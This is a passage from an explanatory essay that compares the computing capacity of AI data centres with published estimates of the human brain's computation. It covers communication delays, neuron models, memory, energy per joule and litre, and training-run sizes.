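A machine can also be wide without being slow if most of its messages travel only short distances. The theory of distributed computing measures how local a task is by counting the rounds of messages between neighbours that it requires. *A LOCAL View of the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2023) gives two examples. To check that no two neighbours in a network have the same colour, each member compares its colour with those next to it, which takes one round however large the network is. Checking that a set of links forms a tree, which has no loops, is harder. The links near a member of a very long loop can be the same as those near a member of a long open chain, so information has to travel much further to tell them apart.

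Many physical simulations are like the colouring example. The weather over Paris in the next minute depends on the air nearby, so the processor simulating Paris mainly needs data from those simulating the surrounding area. If the processors are laid out like the map, the machine can grow to simulate the whole planet without the typical message having to travel farther.

Sandberg thinks minds work partly this way. The human mind as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, yet people can react quickly because lower-level systems handle most perception and behaviour by themselves. Slower systems intervene when necessary. Sandberg conjectures that a mind with more such levels could be much larger and still act as one. Even without the extra levels, a human-like mind running at human speed could extend over about 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it.

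Another remedy is to overlap messages with computing. A processor that has to wait 10,000 cycles for a reply loses no time if it has 10,000 cycles of other work to do. That work must not depend on the reply, and a machine twice as wide needs twice as much of it. Bilardi and Preparata concluded that hiding delays this way ultimately becomes infeasible. Ballard, Demmel, Holtz and colleagues (2012) describe a related limit for matrix multiplication. With the best methods, doubling the number of processors halves the total time, including communication, but only up to a certain number of processors. Beyond that number, communication time no longer shrinks in proportion.

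A builder can also accept slower steps in exchange for a larger machine. Jeffrey Shainline (2018), in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, considers networks of artificial neurons that compute electronically and communicate with light. Shainline assumes that a signal must be able to cross the network within one cycle of its shared rhythm. If the rhythm has f cycles per second, the network can be v ÷ f wide. With units of width w, the number that fit is

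units = (v ÷ (w × f))ⁿ

where n is 2 for a flat network and 3 for a solid one. Halving f in a flat network makes room for four times as many units. Each unit goes through half as many cycles per second, so the whole network does twice as much work per second as before.

At a million cycles per second, such a network could be about 300 metres wide, the size of a large data centre. At four cycles per second, a frequency at which the human cortex combines information from distant regions, it could cover the surface of the Earth. The data-centre network would combine information across its whole width 250,000 times as often as the brain does, despite being far larger. These figures are upper limits for hardware that nobody has built on such a scale, and they allow only for a one-way trip at the full speed of light. A real network with switches would be slower, but even with a hundredfold loss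 it would combine information 2,500 times as often as the brain.

Distance therefore prevents a builder from maximizing both width and speed on the same closely connected problem. A building-sized machine need not be slower than a brain, but how much of its advantage remains depends on the problem.

The gain from adding processors is largest for problems that split into independent parts. Vitányi's ball of 2⁶⁰ processors is an example, although he meant it as a warning. If checking one combination takes a nanosecond, a single processor would need about 36 years to check 2⁶⁰ of them. The ball would need several microseconds, nearly all of it for signals to travel out and back. That is slower than the 60 nanoseconds of the idealised model, but still far faster than a single processor.

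Matrix multiplication lies in between, because each number in the result depends on only one row and one column. Karp and colleagues found that it keeps benefiting from larger machines long after the Fourier transform and the conjugate gradient method have stopped benefiting. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and every output depends on every input. The conjugate gradient method solves large systems of equations, and it has to add up numbers from the entire machine in every round.

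Gustafson's colleagues used conjugate gradients in one of their simulations, of the stresses in a beam, and got a speedup of 1,021 on 1,024 processors. Their processors were so slow that the time spent on signals hardly mattered. Chips have since become many thousands of times faster while the speed of light has stayed the same, so processors running the same method now spend a much larger share of their time waiting for signals.

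Extra processors don't speed up a calculation in which every operation needs the result of the one before, because only one processor can work at a time. The best machine for such a calculation is a single fast chip with its data as close as possible.

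## The case that counting operations overstates the gap

Even if distance did not limit a campus, operations per second might be a poor way to compare it with a brain. Critics argue that simple models miss most of what a neuron does, that moving data is harder for chips than calculating, and that many users share a site's total. Each of these points would reduce the ratio between machine and brain by some factor. Critics also object that people learn from far less data, which would not change the ratio but would mean that it does not predict results.

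### What one neuron does

The simplest way to count the brain's operations is to treat each signal that crosses a synapse, a connection between two neurons, as one operation. In *The Brain vs. Deep Learning*, Tim Dettmers (2015) gives figures of about 10 trillion synapses and 200 firings per second, which multiply to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Dettmers, a computer scientist who develops ways to run large models on less hardware, thinks this method leaves out most of a neuron's computation. A neuron receives its signals through branches called dendrites. When enough charge builds up in a dendrite, it can produce its own electrical spike, which amplifies the signals in neighbouring branches. Some of the processing therefore happens before the signals reach the cell body, whereas the simple model treats dendrites as wires and leaves all the adding to the cell body. Dettmers compares a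 neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of AI model that slides small tables of weights, called filters, over an image and keeps the strongest responses.

The estimate gives each neuron its own filters and counts the arithmetic. A filter's size is the number of branches per dendrite, times the number of dendrites, times five time steps, which are included because charge stays in the cell for a while. Granule cells, tiny neurons that make up 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion, each get a filter of 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 weights. The much rarer Purkinje cells have about 1,000 dendrites each and get 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000. After including the signals between cells, Dettmers estimates 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, about 500,000 times the simple count. Abilene's peak would then equal only about two brains. Dettmers considers even this a lower bound, because it ignores gene regulation,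 the brain's non-neuronal cells and much else.

There are two reasons to doubt the figure. First, both cell types belong to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Dettmers attributes almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, but almost all of its important functions to the cerebrum, which includes the cortex. Second, his choice of method raises the total. Brain simulations usually use a calculation that needs fewer operations, and Dettmers accepts that it is accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He chose convolution because a model built from it can also learn.

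Energy is another problem, as the reader Dirk Bruere pointed out in a comment on the post. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. That is about six for each of Dettmers's operations, and a digital circuit erases far more than six bits in a multiplication. The brain can reach 10²¹ operations per second only if charge spreading through a dendrite gets the same result without carrying out the individual steps. The figure is therefore better understood as the number of operations per second a computer would need to imitate a brain in one particular way.

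A builder who wants only the brain's abilities may not have to imitate it so closely. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the researcher Steven Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a machine with human abilities would need. Dettmers called it "rather arrogant" to expect better algorithms than the brain's when nobody knows how the brain learns. He saw some truth in the comparison with aeroplanes, which fly well without copying a bird in detail, but asked how much detail can be left out.

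Since then, AI has taken over mental work that people used to do. In January 2026, after eight months of using AI agents, Dettmers wrote that they should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text. Each agent runs on a small fraction of a data centre, far below Dettmers's figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s. A machine can therefore do a good deal of skilled mental work without matching that figure, though we can't infer from this how much a neuron computes.

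### Feeding the arithmetic

Dettmers also objected to how people count a computer's operations. He wrote that by 2015, chips took longer to fetch data than to calculate with it.

Two supercomputer tests show how much this matters. Linpack, which decides the TOP500 ranking, solves a dense system of equations and uses each number many times after fetching it. HPCG uses the conjugate gradient method, which does little arithmetic with each number it fetches. LineShine in Shenzhen, the current leader on both, reached 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on Linpack and 2.2 × 10¹⁶, or 1 per cent of that speed, on HPCG, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Aurora in Illinois ran HPCG at about 0.6 per cent of its Linpack speed, based on the scores in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) and *HPCG* (2026).

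Dettmers used the HPCG benchmark to predict when a supercomputer would match his estimate for the brain. The leading machine at the time scored 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and he gave dates from 2037 to 2078, depending on how quickly scores doubled. The top score has since doubled about every 2.2 years, which would put the date around 2060. But Abilene has already passed his brain estimate when measured by peak 8-bit operations.

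In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers attributes the problem to distance inside the chip. A chip keeps the data it needs most often in caches, small memories close to the arithmetic circuits. Larger caches use the same technology as smaller ones but are slower because their data has further to travel. Smaller transistors have improved arithmetic much more quickly than they have improved data movement, and memory now takes up most of a chip's area. Dettmers writes that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations per second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough, so the extra operations would be "useless FLOPS".

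The GPUs at Abilene are a good example. Each can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second but can read only about 8 terabytes per second from its main memory, so to stay busy it has to do more than 600 operations with every byte. A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it writes for one user, it has to read its active parameters again for every token, and it uses each for only one multiplication and one addition. If a parameter fills one byte, the chip does

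2 × 8 × 10¹² = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations per second,

or 0.3 per cent of its peak.

Engineers avoid most of this loss by using each parameter for hundreds of tokens at once. In training, the tokens come from many passages of text, and in a running model they come from many users. The work then becomes multiplying large matrices, which takes a lot of arithmetic per number. Two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices contain 200 million numbers, and multiplying them uses each number 10,000 times. Chips doing this kind of work come much closer to their peak than LineShine does on HPCG, and they still have room to improve. In FirstMark's podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?*, the computer scientist Dan Fu answered Dettmers by pointing to the capacity that existing chips leave unused.

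### Counting connections instead of operations

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares brains and computers by how fast they pass signals along connections. The research group argues that communication may limit the brain too, since it takes up much of the brain's mass and at least a tenth of its energy. Communication is also easier to estimate than computation, because nerve impulses carry nearly all of the brain's long-distance signals.

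TEPS, or "traversed edges per second", is the score on a test called Graph500. The test gives a computer a huge network of points with random links, or edges, between them. From one starting point, the computer finds every point linked to it, then every point linked to those, and so on until it has covered the network. Its score is the number of links divided by the time taken. The test needs little arithmetic, but the next piece of data it needs may be anywhere in the machine.

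A brain can't take the test, so AI Impacts counts how many signals cross its synapses each second:

TEPS = number of synapses × average firings per second

The brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses and firing rates of roughly 0.1 to 2 per second, which gives it a score between 18 and 640 trillion. The best computer of 2014, Sequoia in California, scored 23 trillion, near the bottom of that range.

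In November 2025, Nvidia announced a record of 410 trillion TEPS on 8,192 H100s in a Dallas data centre. This was twice the score of Japan's Fugaku, which had led an earlier Graph500 list. Nvidia used about a thousand nodes (separate computers), compared with about 150,000 for Fugaku. Nvidia's programmers avoided moving the data by having the GPUs send small messages to wherever it was and process it there.

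The figure for the 8,192 chips depends heavily on what one counts. The table uses their peak rate for 8-bit operations, 1.6 × 10¹⁹ per second.

| What one counts | Brain, per second | 8,192 H100s, per second | Brain-equivalents on that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation per synaptic signal | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 25,000 to 900,000 |
| Connections followed (TEPS) | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 0.6 to 23 |
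| Operations in Dettmers's model | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.015 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of about 40,000, which is the number of operations these chips could do in the time they take to follow one connection.

This factor probably overstates the machine's handicap. AI Impacts expects random networks to be especially hard to search, so the brain's connections would be easier to follow if more of them are local. On the other hand, the brain has at least five times as many synapses as the 35 trillion links in the network from Nvidia's record run. More importantly, today's AI models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so they rarely need to follow random links. AI Impacts describes its figure as a minimum for a computer that simulates a brain's connections and firing, so it is a better guide to that task than to AI in general.

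Multiplying this discount by Dettmers's would also be wrong, because a machine is limited by whichever it has less of, arithmetic or communication. The lower of the two results is therefore the one to use. If neurons are as complex as Dettmers thinks, the brain does at least 1.7 million operations for every signal that crosses a synapse. The H100s could do only 40,000 in the time they take to pass on one signal, so arithmetic would limit them long before communication did.

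### One site, many users

If a site divides its chips equally among a thousand computing jobs, each job gets a thousandth of the total, and the ratio falls by the same factor. Dettmers argued in an essay about employment that even an agent that can do everything "cannot do everything at the same time", because the supply of GPUs is finite. He concluded that people would still have to decide what agents work on.

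One reply is that sharing chips among jobs is a choice, since the owner of a data center campus can cancel a thousand jobs and give all the chips to one. Owners do something close to this for large training runs.

The owner would gain less with a finished model. A GPU that generates text for hundreds of users at once is efficient because it uses each parameter for all of them. If only one user remains, that user's answer arrives somewhat sooner, but most of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Dettmers notes that large models are cheap to run only for companies with many customers. Much of a site's specified capacity is therefore usable only for work that the operator can divide among many requests.

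One user could supply those requests by running many agents in parallel. Dettmers found that this works well in software engineering, where bugs and new features are often independent, but that most other tasks don't benefit.

### Learning from less

Even a perfect count of operations would not measure how much a system learns from what it sees. Brenden Lake and colleagues (2017) made this objection in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. Their main example was DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. It practised each game for about 924 hours, while the professional player it competed against had practised for about two. DQN still did far worse than the professional on Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes.

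The difference is even larger for language. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on that little text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much.

No conversion factor can correct the ratio for differences in learning. A machine with the same number of operations per second as a brain might learn less from the same experience, or might learn equally well only from experience that nobody could collect. Dettmers adds that extra resources have diminishing returns because "linear progress needs exponential resources". If every tenfold increase in computation brings the same improvement, a machine with a million times the computation is six such steps ahead.

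But these are facts about present algorithms, which change. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from two hours of play each. Its median score across 26 games was slightly above the human one, and it used about 500 times less experience than DQN. Part of its method is to learn how a game behaves and then search through possible future moves, so it makes up for scarce data with more computation. In such cases a larger machine helps with the weakness that critics describe. In a discussion of *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, one commenter likewise objected that better methods keep improving the results that given resources produce.

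Another commenter pointed out that training a very intelligent human takes at most 3 megawatt-hours, the energy a 20-watt brain uses in about 17 years. The computing equipment at Abilene can use that much in 13 seconds. The figure leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth, but it shows that physics allows far more efficient learning than today's models achieve. If engineers find methods that learn as efficiently, they can run them on the enormous machines built for less efficient methods.

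## How many brains' worth of computation a data centre holds

A data centre's size in brains is the number of operations it can do per second divided by the number a brain does. Chip makers publish figures for their hardware, but there are only estimates for the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. A one-gigawatt site full of the newest chips would equal about five billion brains at the lowest estimate and half a millionth of a brain at the highest.

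Some of this range reflects ignorance about the brain, but some arises because the researchers were asking different questions. Moravec asked what it would take to match human behaviour, while Sandberg and Bostrom asked what it would take to copy a brain into a computer. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation would be enough for any mental task that a brain can do.

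### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec looked for a piece of the nervous system whose job programmers already knew how to give to a computer. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the 1990s needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

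100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which led Moravec to 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Scaling by volume rather than neuron count makes a large difference to the estimate. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and put the brain at 10¹². Nothing in the method shows which scaling is right, or whether the rest of the brain resembles the retina.

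Moravec checked the estimate for a brain against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use about a thirtieth of his brainpower for chess. This is weak support, because his guess at that fraction happens to make the numbers agree. Chess programs on ordinary phones now play better than Deep Blue did, so such a comparison depends on how good the program is as well as on the brain.

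Moravec's figure comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. The estimate assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

### Copying a brain in more or less detail

An emulation is a computer model of a brain's parts that behaves as the original does. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 what one would require at several levels of detail. For each level they multiplied the number of parts by the operations needed to update one part and by the number of updates per second. Carlsmith and AI Impacts report these results:

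| Level of detail | What the computer keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | The average activity of each group | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in small sections of each neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each section | 10²⁵ |
| Protein complexes | Also the states of proteins | 10²⁷ |
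| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ |

Sandberg and Bostrom also polled attendees at a workshop on brain emulation. Most expected the necessary level of detail to lie between the spiking network and the metabolome, whose computing requirements differ by a factor of ten million. Carlsmith points out that people who attend such a workshop aren't a random sample of experts. He also found that one entry in the table doesn't follow from the method. A spiking network with 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the figure given.

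The higher levels show how much computation a copy of a brain would need if no simplification worked. They are poor guides to when a machine could match human abilities, because that may not require imitating a brain so closely.

### Counting only the signals that arrive

Carlsmith compares his task to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. A builder can find a sufficient number of bricks by working out how many would replace the steel, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

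His main method estimates the computation needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send each other. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only if it changes what the cell sends out, so a model can leave out or summarise the rest. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and the question is how often a signal reaches each of them. Many older estimates assumed about 100 times a second. Carlsmith objects that the brain couldn't afford this. According to a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, an average of just 1.8 firings per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore takes 0.1 to 1 per second:

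10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. Computing the new voltage takes one addition, or one FLOP. The addition does not need to be very precise, because studies have found that synaptic strengths and neuron voltages carry only a few bits of information, up to about seven. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate.

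Real synapses are more complicated. For example, the effect of a signal builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows at least 40 FLOP for this. The model also has to include learning and whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith's full range for all of this is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper end is enough for a hundred operations per signal, even at the highest count of signals.

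Carlsmith's estimates are lower than the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a spiking network mostly because he counts computation at a synapse only when a signal arrives. An emulation that runs in one-millisecond steps updates every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived, and signals are at least a thousand times rarer than these updates. He regards the computation needed to update idle synapses as an engineering problem, not as part of what the brain does.

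Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, roughly Dettmers's figure, at less than 10 per cent. Some support comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who compared AI systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and also concluded that 10¹⁵ was enough. Estimates based on neural networks that imitate retinal neurons in detail are higher, but Carlsmith gives them little weight.

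There are good reasons not to trust any of these numbers very far. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change everything, and failed to work out how it processes information. If those methods can't explain a simple chip, neuroscientists using them may also have missed important things in the brain.

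Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, talked to more than 30 experts and found that their views depended largely on their starting point. Some started from a simple model that had had some success and wanted evidence before adding to it, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. There was so little evidence that neither group could easily persuade the other. Carlsmith adds that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower estimates.

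His range is still the most useful one for comparing abilities, because it concerns what brains can do and because researchers can measure two of its three factors, the number of synapses and the firing rate. The third factor, the number of operations per signal, remains the weak point, and Dettmers disagrees with him about it.

### What a gigawatt buys at the end of 2026

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculated the computing power of a ten-gigawatt system built from Nvidia's GB200 racks. Each rack does 3.6 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) at peak and needs 196 kilowatts, including cooling and other overhead. Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 racks, which together do about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 1.8 × 10²¹ per gigawatt.

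Nvidia has since put a successor, Vera Rubin, into full production. It also has 72 GPUs to a rack, but Nvidia gives the rack's peak as 1.26 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. The company's planning guide allows 227 kilowatts per rack at the highest power setting. If overheads add 10 per cent, which Nvidia assumes in an example in the same guide,

1 GW ÷ (227 kW × 1.1) ≈ 4,000 racks

4,000 racks × 1.26 × 10¹⁸ = 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

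Nvidia advertises 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s per gigawatt. To reach that figure, an operator has to install up to 40 per cent more GPUs than the site could run at full power and let software move unused power to the chips that need it. Nvidia acknowledges that training leaves less unused power to move than running finished models does, so 5 × 10²¹ is the safer estimate.

The rise from 1.8 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in one generation overstates the improvement in the chips, because the first figure uses Epoch AI's allowance of nearly 50 per cent for overheads and the second uses Nvidia's 10 per cent. With Epoch AI's allowance, a gigawatt of Rubin racks would do 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about twice the GB200 figure.

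Even this improvement depends on the number format. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) calculate in *Vera Rubin* that the new GPU does about 3.5 times as many 4-bit and 8-bit operations as the GB200, but only 1.6 times as many at 16 bits. The rack uses 1.7 times as much power, so there has been no gain per watt at 16 bits. The same gigawatt site could do 10²² operations per second at 4 bits, 5 × 10²¹ at 8 bits and 1.2 × 10²¹ at 16 bits. The 8-bit figure is the natural one to compare with Carlsmith's, because he assumed 8-bit operations in the brain.

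### From one brain to hundreds of millions

In practice, chips run well below their peak speed, mainly because they wait for data. For training, Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 30 per cent, and the runs in its database range from 17 to 55 per cent. The table divides the output of a one-gigawatt site by four estimates of the brain's computation: the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range, and Dettmers's figure.

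| One-gigawatt site | FLOP/s | Brains at 10¹³ | Brains at 10¹⁵ | Brains at 10¹⁷ | Brains at Dettmers's 1.1 × 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 8-bit, peak | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 500 million | 5 million | 50,000 | 4.7 |
| Rubin, 8-bit, 30% | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 150 million | 1.5 million | 15,000 | 1.4 |
| Rubin, 16-bit, 30% | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 35 million | 350,000 | 3,500 | 0.3 |
| GB200, 8-bit, 30% | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 55 million | 550,000 | 5,500 | 0.5 |

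A data centre holds somewhere between a third of a brain's worth of computation and half a billion brains' worth. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from estimates of the brain's computation, which change the result by a factor of a hundred million. The choice of chip, number format and utilisation changes it by a factor of about 15.

The count falls further if each brain has to be emulated. At 30 per cent utilisation and 8-bit precision, the Rubin site could run 1,500 spiking-network emulations at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s each. Emulating one brain at the electrophysiology level would take nearly seven such sites. At the metabolome level, it would take about 6,600 gigawatts, roughly twice the average output of all the world's power stations.

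Carlsmith's lower counts require hardware that can skip idle synapses, and today's chips do this badly. In a brain model with millisecond steps, at least 999 of every 1,000 updates would be for synapses that had received no signal. Rubin can skip some zeros automatically, but as Chu and colleagues explain, this raises its 4-bit speed by at most about 40 per cent, and many engineers doubt it will achieve even that. A faithful simulation of the brain's signals on such chips would therefore need much more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An AI model that does the same tasks in a way that suits the chips would not have this problem.

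The estimates also determine how far apart the parts of a machine with one brain's worth of computation would have to be. A single Rubin GPU does about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at 30 per cent utilisation.

| Brain estimate | Rubin GPUs to match one brain | Space they take up |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 0.002 | A small part of one chip |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.2 | Part of one chip |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 19 | A quarter of a rack |
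| Dettmers, 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 205,000 | 2,800 racks, drawing 0.7 gigawatts |

If the brain's computation falls anywhere in Carlsmith's range, a machine that matches one brain fits in a single rack, where signals travel only a metre or two. Distance then affects only how well a machine combines the computation of many brains. If Dettmers is right, a machine has to fill most of a campus to match one brain, and the delays between buildings affect everything it does.

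### Memory runs out first

Carlsmith's estimates assume that the machine has enough memory and can access it fast enough. Moravec estimated a brain's memory at 100 terabytes, counting one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory next to its GPUs, so storing one brain would take five racks. The gigawatt site could store about 830 brains, or 3,000 if it also used the slower memory attached to its ordinary processors. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, it could do enough arithmetic for 1.5 million brains.

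Moravec observed that computers throughout history had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and that his figures for the brain had the same ratio. Rubin does 60,000 operations per second for each byte of its fast memory. Moravec described machines with a high ratio of speed to memory as fast but limited to small programs.

Many copies of one model can share a single set of parameters, as many users share one today, although each copy needs some memory of its own. A site with enough arithmetic for a million brains could therefore run many copies of one mind much more easily than a million different minds. A capable mind may also need far less than 100 terabytes. In 2025 the largest model whose details Epoch AI knew, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had 2 trillion parameters, which would fill 2 terabytes at one byte each.

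### Energy and space

A gigawatt could power 50 million human brains at 20 watts each. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the Rubin site matches the computation of 5 million brains at peak and 1.5 million at 30 per cent utilisation, so the brain does 10 to 33 times as much computation per joule. Compared with the site at peak, the brain is a thousand times as efficient if it performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and ten million times as efficient on Dettmers's figure. If the brain performs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the site at peak is ten times as efficient as the brain.

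This comparison favours the brain a little, because the site's gigawatt includes cooling and power conversion, while the brain's 20 watts leave out the heart, lungs and gut that keep it alive. A whole body uses about 100 watts, so a gigawatt supports 10 million people. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the human lead then falls to a factor of two when the site runs at peak and about seven when it runs at 30 per cent of peak.

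At 30 per cent utilisation and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, each brain-equivalent draws about 670 watts, a quarter of what an electric kettle uses. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about seven cents an hour. The data centre's owner may not care about this power use, since they can pay many times that amount if the machine does useful work.

Computation per litre depends on where one draws the boundary. Suppose a rack is 0.6 metres wide, 1.2 metres deep and 2.2 metres high, or about 1,600 litres. A Rubin rack of that size does 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per litre at peak. A 1.3-litre brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has almost the same density.

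Most of a data centre, however, is corridors, pipes, power equipment and air rather than racks. One of Abilene's buildings has a floor area of 45,000 square metres, and if it is 10 metres high, its volume is 450 million litres. Its 50,000 GPUs do 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 6 × 10¹¹ per litre. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does about 1,400 times as many operations per litre as the building, and even at 10¹³ it does 14 times as many. A builder could therefore shorten the distances inside the machine by removing a lot of empty space, provided that the cooling could keep up.

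### A lifetime of thought and a training run

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s completes about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. The largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Developers now publish little about their training, so larger runs have probably taken place.

If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 500 human brains do by age 30. The equivalent is 50,000 brains at 10¹³ FLOP/s and five at 10¹⁷. On Dettmers's figure, a single brain would do as much computation as the training run in about five days.

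The comparison also tests the estimates. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, people acquire their abilities with a small fraction of the computation that developers use to train a model. Evolution may explain part of the difference, and better learning methods may explain more. Someone who doubts that the brain learns so much more efficiently could instead conclude that this estimate is too low.

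At 30 per cent utilisation, the Rubin site would do the 10²⁴ operations of a 30-year life in 11 minutes, and could repeat Grok 4's training run in about four days. These speeds require nearly 300,000 GPUs to work on the training at the same time, but a person's experiences come one after another, and each builds on those before it.

### Where the answers change

In each comparison between a brain and a machine, the two are equal at some estimate of the brain's computation. If the true figure is lower than that estimate, the machine computes more than the brain.

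| Comparison | Equal at this brain estimate, machine at peak | Machine at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per litre, whole Abilene building | 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Operations per joule, Rubin site | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Operations per litre, Rubin rack | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Total operations per second, Rubin rack | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total operations per second, one-gigawatt Rubin site | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

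On all four brain estimates, the brain does more computation per litre than a data centre building, and a gigawatt of Rubin chips at 8 bits does more operations than one brain. On Dettmers's figure the chips lead only narrowly, and at 16 bits and 30 per cent utilisation they no longer lead. Whether the brain or the data centre is more energy-efficient depends on which estimate in Carlsmith's range is used, as does the comparison between a brain and a rack of the same volume. Throughout that range, though, the Rubin site at 8 bits and 30 per cent utilisation does at least as much arithmetic as 15,000 brains.

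Epoch AI found that the largest site's computing capacity was doubling every seven months. At that pace, capacity would grow a hundredfold, the difference between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, in less than four years, and a millionfold, the difference between 10¹⁵ and Dettmers's figure, in about twelve. Nobody knows whether growth can continue that long. If it does, and the brain estimate is too low by either factor, data centres will still match a million brains, only later.

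## How much communication training needs inside one site

Repeating Grok 4's training in four days would require nearly 300,000 GPUs. Whether that many GPUs can train one model together depends on how much data they have to send each other and how much of the work has to happen in sequence.

### One training step

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies the list by tables of parameters to produce a new list of the same length. Engineers call these numbers activations and the length of the list the model's width.

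A training step starts with a batch of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used batches of about 3.2 million tokens. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Life of a Token* that this equals 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. In the forward pass, the model processes the batch from the first layer to the last and predicts each next token. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which measures how much each parameter contributed to the errors. The optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes, then updates every parameter before the next step begins.

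For each token, the forward pass takes two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass takes four, because each layer has to calculate how its parameters affected the error and also how its input did. Altogether,

FLOP per step = 6 × parameters × tokens in the batch

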